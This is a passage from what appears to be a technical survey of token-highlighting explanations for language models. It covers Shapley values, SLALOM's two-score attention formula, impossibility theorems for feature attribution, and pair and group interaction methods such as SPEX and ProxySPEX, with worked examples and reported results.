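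The methods did better at locating the answer in a passage that the model had used. Sun and colleagues averaged the reciprocal of the answer token's rank in each highlight, so a method that always ranked it first would score 1. With one conflicting passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for token replacement. Integrated gradients thus often ranked the answer among the first few tokens but gave little indication of whether the model had taken it from the passage. This suggests that a highlight can identify the right word without showing how that word affected the model's output.

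The methods did worse on longer inputs. In the two datasets whose passages average several hundred tokens, token replacement and integrated gradients tended to favour the passage nearer to the question, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove the preference. Sun and colleagues caution that it might come partly from the models, which can also be sensitive to position. They also examined failures in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but the highlighting method did not rank the answer among the top five tokens. Some of these highlights marked punctuation and words like "The", while others marked names close to the answer or words from the question.

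Sun and colleagues' results show that a good deletion score can be misleading. Across their study, the last-layer attention head was among the worst methods at revealing the source. Yet with one conflicting passage and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it had the best comprehensiveness of the four methods on both datasets they checked. With Pythia, a model of similar size, it had the lowest.

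Some of these failures come from the method used to produce the highlights rather than from highlighting itself. MechLight and the simpler attention method both output a list of weights over the tokens, but MechLight's weights were more informative, so highlights can show some of the information that the simpler method missed. MechLight has an advantage, though, because it must be given both competing answers beforehand, and a user rarely knows both. Answers from memory are harder to explain with highlights because the knowledge is in the model's parameters, outside the input. A highlight can only hint at that knowledge through low scores for the passage.

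The largest models in this study have more than twenty times as many parameters as the largest DeBERTa model, but they are still small by current standards. Sun and colleagues suggest that much larger models may use more of the network to find an answer, so the weights of a single head would give a less complete account. Their test also requires one dominant source, so it leaves open what happens when an answer combines several passages, or a passage with memory.

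### Three questions about one decision

Someone who wants a decision "fully explained" may want to know which tokens mattered, how they combined, or what steps the model took to compute its output. The invented model of the sleeping guitarist shows how much these answers can differ.

| Question | Answer for the invented model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens mattered? | "asleep" and "plays" | The output with and without each token |
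| How did they combine? | "plays" raised the probability only when "asleep" was present | The output for combinations of tokens |
| By what steps did the model compute its output? | Unknown | Measurements or changes inside the model |

Highlighting the two words shows which tokens mattered, but not that "plays" had no effect by itself. Finding that out requires comparing all four combinations.

Even those four results don't show which steps the model took. One model might represent the man as awake because he is playing, then detect a conflict with "asleep". Another might have learned that "asleep" usually signals a contradiction, especially when the premise contains an action verb. Both could produce the same probabilities for all four combinations, so deleting these words could not distinguish them. The models would differ on other inputs. If the premise says that a man is playing dead,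 the first model might detect no conflict with "asleep", while the second would still predict a contradiction.

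## What one score per token can and cannot represent

Suppose two models behave differently on the same text, but a highlighting method gives both the same scores. A reader who has only the scores can't tell which behaviour they describe. We can therefore call a form of explanation fully expressive for a set of behaviours if different behaviours always get different explanations.

The definition depends on what counts as a behaviour. Deletion, LIME and Shapley values all use the model's outputs on shortened versions of the text, so a natural choice is the list of its outputs on all 2ⁿ subsets of the n tokens. For the 12 words about the sleeping guitarist, a highlight reduces 4,096 outputs to 12 scores. Even the full list omits the model's outputs on texts with reordered or replaced words.

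Each Shapley value is a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs, so linear algebra gives the exact loss of information. For a text of n tokens, even if the reader also knows the output for the empty text, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 independent ways to change the other outputs without changing any score. That is one way for two tokens and 4,083 for 12 tokens. Comparing the number of scores with the number of outputs wouldn't be enough to prove this loss, because the digits of one number could in principle encode many numbers.

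Computing Shapley values more accurately would not recover this information. Exact Shapley values already average over every subset, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains, and this averaging removes the differences between subsets.

### Four behaviours with two tokens

Two tokens are enough to show what gets lost. Consider four invented models whose output depends only on which of the two tokens are present:

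- **AND** outputs 1 only if both tokens are present. A film-review classifier behaves this way if it counts "not bad" as praise but finds no praise in "not" or "bad" alone.
- **OR** outputs 1 if at least one token is present. In "a brilliant, superb film", either adjective may be enough for a positive label.
- **Exclusive or** outputs 1 if exactly one token is present. Take "The plot is not uninteresting", with "un" as a separate token, and let 1 stand for a negative label. Either "not" or "un" alone makes the sentence negative, but together they cancel out.
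- **Additive** outputs 0.5 for each token present, whatever the other token does.

A token's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders of arrival. With AND, the first token to arrive contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each averages 1/2. With OR, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each averages 1/2. With exclusive or, the first raises the output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so each averages 0.

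The table also shows deletion scores and the linear formula that best fits the outputs when all four combinations have equal weight. R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the formula reproduces.

| | AND | OR | Exclusive or | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with either token alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
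| Shapley value of each token | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Slope for each token in the linear fit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Intercept of the linear fit | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| R² of the linear fit | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Deletion score of each token | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

AND, OR and the additive model have the same Shapley values and the same slopes, so their highlights look identical, but the models respond differently to an edit. Removing one of the highlighted words lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the AND model and from 1 to 0.5 in the additive model, but leaves it at 1 in the OR model. The Shapley values would be 1/2 and 1/2 no matter what the model outputs when only one token is present, as long as that output is the same for both tokens.

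When a model's label is the exclusive or of two tokens, both tokens score zero, as they would if the model ignored them, even though removing either one changes the label.

Two different models can also have the same Shapley values in the sleeping guitarist example. In the invented model, "plays" had no effect without "asleep", and the Shapley values were 0.20 for "plays" and 0.60 for "asleep". A second model could give a probability of contradiction of 0.10 with neither word, 0.30 with "plays" alone, 0.70 with "asleep" alone and 0.90 with both. Its Shapley values would also be 0.20 and 0.60, even though "plays" raises the probability by itself in this model.

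Deletion scores distinguish all four models in the table, but they can't distinguish every pair of models. A model that outputs 1 when both tokens are present or both are absent has deletion scores of 1 and 1, the same as AND. The two models differ only when both tokens are removed, and deletion scores don't use that output. Any fixed linear rule that turns 2ⁿ outputs into n scores will give some different models the same scores, and the choice of rule only changes which ones.

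*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) calls Shapley values "limited in expressivity" because they cannot show when features reinforce or duplicate each other. Adding scores for groups of tokens recovers the missing information but makes the explanation longer.

Scores can also differ when the model stays the same. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet their requirements, but the proof assumes that the output for every subset of words is already fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open how to define those outputs. Deleting a word, covering it with a placeholder and averaging over possible replacements can produce different outputs, and so different scores.

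### What the colours leave out

A defender of highlights could reply that these methods compute more than the colours. LIME's linear formula also has an intercept, which in the table is −1/4 for AND and 1/4 for OR. The R² of 2/3 shows that no additive formula reproduces the outputs exactly. Anyone with access to the model can also remove one word and see how the output changes.

This reply works well for two tokens. Only two sets of outputs match the AND model's two slopes, intercept and R². One is AND itself. The other gives −1/2 for the empty text, which is impossible if the outputs are probabilities. A reader with those four numbers could therefore reconstruct all of the model's outputs.

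It works less well for Shapley values, whose intercept is the output for the empty text. That output is 0 for all four models, so it can't distinguish them. It also fails for longer texts. With 12 tokens, the slopes, intercept and R² are only 14 numbers, while there are 4,096 outputs to describe. A low R² would mean the formula is wrong somewhere but wouldn't identify the words responsible. Removal tests can identify them, but their results are extra evidence that isn't in the highlight.

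A better defence of token scores is that a model that could combine 12 tokens in thousands of ways might still behave almost additively on most texts. The scores would then be nearly complete, and a high R² would confirm it. How much a highlight loses in practice therefore depends on the models people use.

### Why attention averages instead of adding

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text mainly through attention. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argued that this design makes additive explanations a poor fit. They worked with classifiers that choose between two labels and measured the output as log odds:

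F = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the positive label. Log odds are 0 when p is 0.5, and they can rise or fall without limit. The scale matters because a model can be additive in log odds without being additive in probability. Suppose the log odds start at −4 and two words each add 2. Either word alone raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, but together they raise it to 0.50.

The argument of Leemann and colleagues begins with a single attention layer. The model reads its answer from one position in the text, and attention supplies that position with

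s = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Each v is a list of numbers computed from one token, and the α are the attention weights, which add up to 1. The rest of the network receives only s and the embedding of the token at that position.

Suppose a review consists of the word "perfect" repeated k times. All the tokens are the same, so every v is the same, every weight is 1/k, and the average is v for any k. The embedding at the reading position is also the same each time, so the network must give the same output for one "perfect" as for twenty. An additive model with a weight w for "perfect" would output b + w for one copy and b + 2w for two, where b is a constant, so it can match the network for every k only if w is zero.

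Leemann and colleagues derived a general result, Proposition 4.1, from this contradiction. A single-layer transformer of the kind they define cannot equal an additive model on all texts up to some maximum length of two or more tokens, even if a word's weight may depend on its position. The exceptions are functions that are constant or depend only on the first token.

Adding layers does not help if the model has no information about position. After the first layer, every position in the repeated text holds the same numbers, which don't depend on k, so the same reasoning applies to every later layer. It also applies to models that let each token attend only to itself and earlier ones, as GPT models do, because averaging i identical items gives the same result for every i. Adding attention heads does not help either, because no head's output depends on the length.

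A real four-layer BERT model behaved much as the theory predicts:

| Input | Log odds of a positive label |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

According to the first two rows, "perfect" adds nothing in second position. An additive model must therefore predict −2.6 for "worst perfect", the same as for "worst" alone. But BERT's output was 0.0, which is close to the average of the values for "perfect" and "worst".

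### Training transformers on additive data

Leemann and colleagues also tested whether transformers could learn an additive rule from examples. They gave ten words fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect", 0.6 for "good", 0 for "movie" and −1.5 for "worst". They then generated random texts averaging 15 words, added up each text's weights to get the log odds of a positive label, and drew its label at random using those odds.

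After training on these texts, each model received "perfect" repeated a growing number of times. The correct log odds rise by 1.5 with each copy. Simple fully connected networks followed this increase with some error. BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 gave almost the same output for any number of copies, however many layers they had. SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were correspondingly higher than the true weight of 1.5 in short texts and lower in long ones.

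If a model's output barely depends on the number of copies of a word, dividing that output among more copies should give each copy a smaller score. So the SHAP scores may have described the transformers correctly and still misled anyone who took them as facts about the data. The constant outputs could also partly reflect unfamiliar input, because reviews made up entirely of "perfect" were very rare in training.

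Another comparison avoids the second problem. Leemann and colleagues drew 10,000 new texts in the same way as the training data and fitted explanations to the transformers' outputs. A formula based on averaging had a mean squared error 11% to 72% lower than that of a linear formula across all 12 combinations of model and depth. The reductions were largest for BERT, and some of those for GPT-2 were small compared with the measurement uncertainty.

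### Two scores per token

The averaging formula is the explanation method that Leemann and colleagues propose, called SLALOM, short for "Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model". It gives each token two numbers. The value v is the log odds the token would produce alone, and the importance s controls how much weight the token gets when others are present:

F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ))

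The second sum runs over all the tokens in the text, so the weights add up to 1, as they do in attention.

Suppose "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of −2, while "worst" has a value of −3 and an importance of 2 (invented numbers). The weights are 0.018 for "the" and 0.982 for "worst", so the two words together give

0.018 × 0.5 + 0.982 × (−3) ≈ −2.94

Adding the values would have given −2.5. In SLALOM, "the" counts as mildly positive when it stands alone but has almost no effect next to "worst", and a single score can't represent both facts. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern for "the" in a real film review.

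If a model follows the formula exactly, a few tests are enough to find all its scores. Running each token alone gives its value. Running two tokens together gives an output between their values, and its position between them gives their relative weights. In the example, −2.94 lies 1.8% of the way from −3 to 0.5, so "the" has 1.8% of the weight. For n different tokens this takes 2n − 1 runs, far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed for exact Shapley values.

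Real models follow the formula only roughly, and Leemann and colleagues found this minimal procedure numerically unstable. They therefore developed two versions that fit the scores to many samples. The faster version uses random pairs of tokens from the text, while the more accurate one deletes up to five tokens at a time, much like LIME.

SLALOM can represent the OR model almost directly. If "brilliant" and "superb" both have a value of 3, the output is 3 whether one or both appear. SLALOM cannot represent "not bad", because its output is a weighted average of the word values, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it. If neither word raises the log odds of a positive label by itself, the pair can't either. The same holds when the words are added to the rest of a sentence. SLALOM also cannot represent exclusive or, because two words that each raise the log odds cannot cancel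 each other out.

Doubling the number of scores therefore lets SLALOM represent one important kind of combination but not others. With 12 different tokens, it has 23 free numbers to describe 4,096 outputs. Leemann and colleagues state that it does not cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences.

### How much the extra score helps

To test SLALOM on real reviews, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. The more accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output backwards through its layers to divide it among the tokens. The additive methods all performed about equally, which could mean they were already near the limit for a single score per token.

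SLALOM had no such lead in tests that use only the order of the scores. One test inserts the highest-ranked tokens first and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. On IMDB film reviews, SLALOM's best version and SHAP tied at an average of 0.032 (lower is better). The caption calls this a deletion test, but the text describes insertion. In the corresponding deletion test, SHAP scored 0.868 and SLALOM 0.866 (higher is better). On Yelp restaurant reviews, SHAP led more clearly in deletion, 0.854 to 0.801.

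These results are consistent because two explanations can rank the words in the same order even when only one predicts how much the output will change. SLALOM may therefore help a lot with predicting the effect of an edit but add little for someone who only wants a short list of influential words.

Speed may also matter. With 5,000 samples per explanation, the faster version of SLALOM took 2.0 seconds and the more accurate version took 3.8, while LIME took 3.9 and SHAP took 11.6.

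The two scores measure partly different things. When Leemann and colleagues compared them with word weights from a simple word-counting classifier, the average rank correlation was 0.64 for the values and 0.34 for the importances. They also suggest that importances often better predict which words people mark as relevant, but the difference was tiny. Importances averaged 0.724 and values 0.716, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

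One case study used SLALOM to look for weaknesses in a BERT film-review classifier. Words such as "anyway", "somehow", "maybe" and "surprised" had strongly negative values and high importance. Four small changes to a review, including adding some of these words, turned a positive prediction negative while leaving the review's meaning essentially unchanged. An ordinary highlight might also have revealed some of these words, but it would not have shown separately which way each word pushes the prediction and how strongly it overrides other words.

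### How far the proof reaches

The proof that transformers cannot be additive leaves out two features of real models. Most transformers add positional embeddings, numbers that mark each token's place in the text. These make the copies of "perfect" differ, so the network could in principle detect how many there are. BERT also places a special marker before every text. Leemann and colleagues treat this marker as an ordinary token, but it changes the repeated-word argument. If the marker and k copies of "perfect" all get equal weight, the marker's share of the average is 1/(k + 1), and a later part of the network could use that share to recover k.

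Leemann and colleagues reply that the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and that there are far too many texts for a network of realistic size to do this. This argument is suggestive but incomplete, because a network can learn a general rule without storing a separate answer for each text. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because unmodified models, with positional embeddings and the marker where the design required it, still failed to learn the additive rule.

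A more basic objection is that LIME and SHAP don't require the model to be additive. The proposition rules out exact equality across all short and long texts, whereas a highlight approximates the outputs for one text, much as a straight line can closely follow a small part of a curve.

The SLALOM formula itself suggests when the approximation should work. According to the formula, deleting token i lowers the log odds by

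αᵢ(vᵢ − F) / (1 − αᵢ)

where F is the output for the complete text. The effect depends on the other tokens through both αᵢ and F. In a long review where every word has a small weight, deleting a few words hardly changes either quantity, so the separate effects nearly add up. If one word dominates, deleting it changes the weight of everything else, and scores measured with that word in place become poor predictions.

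We therefore learn more about the size of the problem from the experiments than from the proof. They show a real gap in accuracy, mostly in small models with 31 to 124 million parameters. Leemann and colleagues also ran SLALOM on a model with 7.1 billion parameters and compared its scores with words that people had marked. They also applied it to versions of GPT-4, but only as a demonstration and without a guarantee that the formula fits. None of these experiments measures how far today's largest models depart from additivity.

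### One number for a whole curve

A single score can lose information even if no two features interact. The reason is that a feature may have many possible values, and the output can rise and fall between them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result about this for methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its average output over a baseline, which can be one input or many.
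- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would have got by itself.

Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP have both properties, apart from some technical conditions for integrated gradients.

The core of the problem is visible with one feature x, an actual value of 2 and a baseline of 0. Consider two constructed models:

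- Model A outputs x/2.
- Model B outputs 1.5x up to x = 1, and 2 − x/2 after that.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But if x rises slightly above 2, Model A's output goes up and Model B's goes down, so a user cannot tell from a positive score which way to change the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this to any two ways the output might depend on a feature near the actual input. Suppose a user sees only the scores and must decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let sensitivity be the probability of answering "rises" for the rising model on which the user does worst, and let specificity be the probability of answering "falls" for the worst falling model. The theorem states that

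specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. So does a user who tosses a coin. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by doing no better than random guessing. The scores alone cannot guarantee anything better, but this is the worst case, so it doesn't imply that half of all conclusions drawn from SHAP are wrong.

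The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to follow either behaviour inside that neighbourhood and straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks are this flexible, but linear models are not. With this flexibility, someone can give the feature any score they choose by adjusting the model's behaviour away from the input while keeping it fixed nearby. The proof does this with models that are sums of separate functions of each feature, so the failure does not require interactions between features.

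Bilodeau and colleagues applied the theorem to two practical tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would get them a better result, such as a loan. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark that affects a model's reading of an X-ray. They cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is unsafe in general, as the two zeros for exclusive-or also show.

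The problem also occurs outside contrived worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of randomly chosen curves, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction in which the model's output actually changes more than a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For both tasks, SHAP and integrated gradients almost always performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients, LIME and smoothed gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

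### What this means for text

None of these experiments used text, and the theorem does not cover the simplest question about a word, whether it is present. If a word can only be present or absent, there are no intermediate values at which the output could vary undetected. If the output depends on that word alone, its Shapley value equals the effect of removing it. With several words, the scores may not show whether the output requires all of them (AND) or any one of them (OR).

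The theorem is more relevant to questions about replacing a word. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their results to extend to features with more than a few separate values, and a position in a sentence can hold thousands of different words. A SHAP score for "guitar" that averages over possible replacements compares "guitar" with that average, so it may not show whether replacing "guitar" with "violin" would raise or lower the probability of contradiction.

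They propose defining the question exactly and then querying the model directly. To check whether a model responds to a feature, they sample values near the feature's actual value, run the model on each and look for a large enough change in output. This method produces no false positives. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, the chance of detecting a real effect approaches 100% as the number of runs grows. Suppose that rate is 1, the user cares about changes in output of 0.01, and the feature may move by 0.05. By their formula, five runs have at least a 92% chance of detecting the effect of a single feature. For ten features that may act together, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

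One run of the model is often enough to test a replacement word. Someone who wants to know what would happen if "violin" replaced "guitar" can edit the text and look at the output, without computing a score for "guitar". The result applies only to that replacement, and testing changes to many words together quickly requires many runs.

### Rankings that change after retraining

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), makes a similar-sounding claim about a different problem. It argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Stable" means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained, and "complete" means that it puts all features in order. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to Bilodeau and colleagues' requirement about sums.

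Caraker and colleagues argue that if two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on one of them, and another run may produce an equally good model that relies on the other. No fixed ranking of the features can be right about both models. The researchers report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and propose averaging the scores of about 25 models and ranking interchangeable features as tied.

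The preprint wrongly says that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Their theorem is about methods that have both. A computer has checked the preprint's own proofs, but this confirms only that the conclusions follow from the stated assumptions, not that real models satisfy them. The preprint's result concerns the average importance of features across several trained models, each of which could still have a perfectly accurate ranking of its own. So even if the result is correct, it doesn't limit how well a highlight can describe one model's decision about one text.

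## Highlighting pairs and groups of tokens

For two tokens, the information that single scores lose fits into one extra number. If v is the model's output, the interaction score of the pair is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The interaction between two tokens is the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. Its value is different for each of the AND, OR, exclusive-or and additive models.

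| Model | Calculation | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −1 |
| Exclusive or | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 | −2 |
| Additive | 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 | 0 |
| Sleeping guitarist | 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.40 |

A positive score means that the tokens reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they duplicate or cancel each other. The second guitarist model, which had the same Shapley values of 0.20 and 0.60, gets an interaction score of 0 because "plays" has the same effect there with or without the other token. The interaction score, the two Shapley values and the output for the empty text are enough to work out all four outputs.

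The interaction score alone is not enough to determine how a model combines two tokens. A model that outputs 0.5 when exactly one token is present, and 0 otherwise, scores −1, the same as OR. The score also depends on the scale of the output. For the two words that each added 2 to the log odds, the score is 0 when computed from log odds, but 0.50 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.28 when computed from probabilities.

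### Pairs in longer texts

In a longer text, a pair's score can change depending on which other words are present. An interaction index averages the score over these contexts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for several such indices. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every context equally, while the Shapley interaction index gives each context size the same total weight.

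Suppose a model outputs 1 if four particular tokens are all present and 0 otherwise. Any two of them interact only when the other two are present, which is one of the four possible cases, so each pair has a Banzhaf index of 1/4. Its Shapley index is 1/3. A reader can't tell from either index that the effect requires all four tokens.

Larger groups can also have scores. The score of three tokens is the pair score of two of them when the third is present, minus their pair score when it is absent. The score of four tokens is calculated from three-token scores in the same way. Scores for groups of every size would describe the model's outputs completely, but there would be as many scores as outputs, so stopping at pairs is a compromise. For the 12 words about the guitarist, it gives one constant, 12 single scores and 66 pair scores to describe 4,096 outputs.

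### Token pairs, directed pairs and span pairs

Sun writes a token-pair highlight as a table with one row and one column per token, where each cell holds a pair's score. One method, Integrated Hessians, computes these scores by extending integrated gradients to second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for one token changes as another token's embedding changes. Other methods use the attention weight between two tokens as the score.

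Some methods give each pair two scores, one per direction. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) defines Bivariate Shapley as a method that scores a token using only the subsets that already contain its partner. For the sleeping guitarist, "asleep" gets 0.40 given "plays", and "plays" gets 0.20 given "asleep". These are not strictly interaction scores, because the same formula gives both tokens of the additive model 0.25 even though they do not interact.

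Isolated token pairs can be hard to read, so other methods join neighbouring words into spans. Sun and colleagues build a graph whose nodes are words and whose edges connect premise words to hypothesis words, weighted by their pair scores. The Louvain algorithm, a standard graph-clustering method, then groups words that have strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. For the premise "A man plays a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis "A man plays an instrument", one cluster might contain "a guitar" and "an instrument". The neighbouring words in each sentence form a span, and the highlight connects the two spans.

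A span pair's score is the average of its token-pair scores. For the spans "a guitar" and "an instrument", if "guitar" and "instrument" score 0.30, "a" and "an" score 0.10, and the other two pairs score 0.05 each (invented numbers), the average is 0.125. The span pair is easier to read than "guitar" and "instrument" marked separately, because it shows a connection readers would otherwise have to guess. But the articles lower its score, and the decision might have been the same without them.

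### SPEX

A text of 100 tokens contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and almost four million groups of four. Methods that score every group up to some size therefore stop working on long inputs. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 features, where a feature can be a word, a sentence or any other unit of the input.

SPEX, short for "Spectral Explainer", searches for the important groups of words without scoring every group. It assumes that only a few small groups matter. In "Her acting never fails to impress", a method with one score per word gives "never" and "fails" separate credit for the positive label, whereas SPEX identifies the double negative.

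The method runs the model on masked texts, in which a placeholder stands in for some of the features. For a classifier, it records the score of the positive class before the model turns it into a probability. For generated text, it records how likely the model is to produce its original answer. It then represents the output for any mask m as a Fourier sum, with one coefficient F(k) for every group of tokens k:

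f(m) = Σ F(k) × (−1)^(number of tokens of k present in m)

Each term changes sign when one token in its group is added or removed. For the sleeping guitarist, the coefficients are 0.40 for the empty group, −0.10 for "plays", −0.30 for "asleep" and 0.10 for the pair. With both words present, the terms are 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.10, which add up to the expected 0.90. The pair's interaction score is four times its coefficient, or 0.40.

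A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ coefficients. SPEX finds the large ones as follows:

1. It runs the model on a random family of 256 masks. So few masks cannot separate all the coefficients, which collapse into 256 sums. Because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It runs the same masks again with some tokens switched, so that present tokens become masked and masked ones become present. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched tokens. Over several rounds, the pattern of signs identifies the group.
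3. It chooses the tokens to switch with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications. Switching tokens one at a time would take n rounds, while the code takes roughly 5 log₂ n and tolerates some wrong signs.
4. It does the same with two more families of masks. Whenever it finds a coefficient, it subtracts it from every sum that contains it, which can expose others.

The coefficients the method finds form a surrogate model. With these settings, a text of 93 to 215 words takes 31,488 runs of the language model, and one of about 1,000 to 2,000 words takes 43,008. A 12-word text would take 21,504 runs, but testing every subset of its words would take only 4,096, so the method is only useful for longer inputs.

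Kang and colleagues tested how well each surrogate predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per text. They used film reviews, DROP (questions about a paragraph that require counting or arithmetic) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles). DistilBERT handled the reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters handled the questions. The table shows R², which falls below 0 when a surrogate predicts worse than always guessing the average output. The "all pairs" column is Faith-Banzhaf, which fits a score for every token and every pair.

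| Input | SPEX | All pairs | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | not feasible | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | not feasible | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | not feasible | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | not feasible | 0.53 | −0.31 |

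Groups clearly help, and on shorter inputs pairs alone provide most of the gain. But the surrogate still fails to explain 29% of the variation for the longest reviews and 43% for the mid-length HotpotQA inputs. SHAP's poor results are unsurprising because its scores only have to add up to the original output, not predict other outputs. Random masks remove about half of a text on average, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of editing one or two words.

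SPEX's explanations can be short. For the longest reviews, it kept 82 terms on average, far fewer than the number of words. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, its top-ranked group of three was exactly the three sentences annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track and there was no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, still answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a harmful interaction between both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". That combination is typical of the original puzzle, so the model may have been repeating the original answer, although the highlighted words alone can't prove this. For the small Llama model, SPEX gave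 negative scores to many words in an irrelevant last sentence about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

### ProxySPEX

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of computation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs because it also assumes that an important group usually contains smaller important groups. If "never", "fails" and "impress" matter as a triple, some of the pairs and single words among them probably matter too.

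To test this, Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients from SPEX explanations of film reviews and image captions. They removed one token at a time from each group and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. On average, it was more than 80% of the time. Single tokens pass this test almost automatically, because removing their only member leaves the empty group. A stricter test required every smaller subset to be on the list. Its rates fell as the list grew, but the results still supported the assumption.

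ProxySPEX works in three steps, with an optional fourth:

1. It runs the model on random masks.
2. It trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the previous ones. A tree splits on one token and then on another, so it builds up groups a token at a time.
3. It calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full set.
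4. It can refit the selected coefficients to the original outputs.

On average across four datasets, R² was about 15% to 25% higher than for LASSO, a linear fit with one score per feature. The film reviews had 256 to 512 words, and a 256-word review needed between 4,096 and 16,384 runs, depending on the budget. With the same budgets, SPEX often did worse than LASSO, so searching for groups can be worse than ignoring them when there are too few runs. Total time fell by a smaller factor than the number of runs, about three for DistilBERT and about five for a model that matches images with captions.

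The assumption fails in some of the cases that single scores miss. In the exclusive-or model, the pair has a Fourier coefficient of −1/2 and each token alone has a coefficient of 0. A tree that splits on one token at a time gains nothing from splitting on either, so it may never find the pair. Butler and colleagues saw this kind of failure when trees predicted poorly in a simulation with ten random groups of five tokens and no smaller groups.

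### Comparing tokens, pairs and spans

Even if pairs or spans lead to better predictions on masked text, they may not be better highlights in other respects. Sun and colleagues compared single tokens, token pairs and span pairs on two models, BERT and BART, and two datasets, SNLI and the fact-checking collection FEVER. They computed each type from Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, for 12 comparisons in all. Every pair connected the two parts of the input, such as premise and hypothesis, so none could pair "not" with "bad" in the same sentence.

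They measured four properties:

- **Faithfulness** combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency, here based on whether the predicted label changed.
- **Agreement with people** compared the highlights with words and links that annotators had marked.
- **Simulatability** was the improvement in a second model's ability to predict the first model's labels when it received the highlights.
- **Complexity** was the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few scores dominate.

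A pair of spans covers more words than a single token, so Sun and colleagues let each type of highlight mark the same number of distinct tokens.

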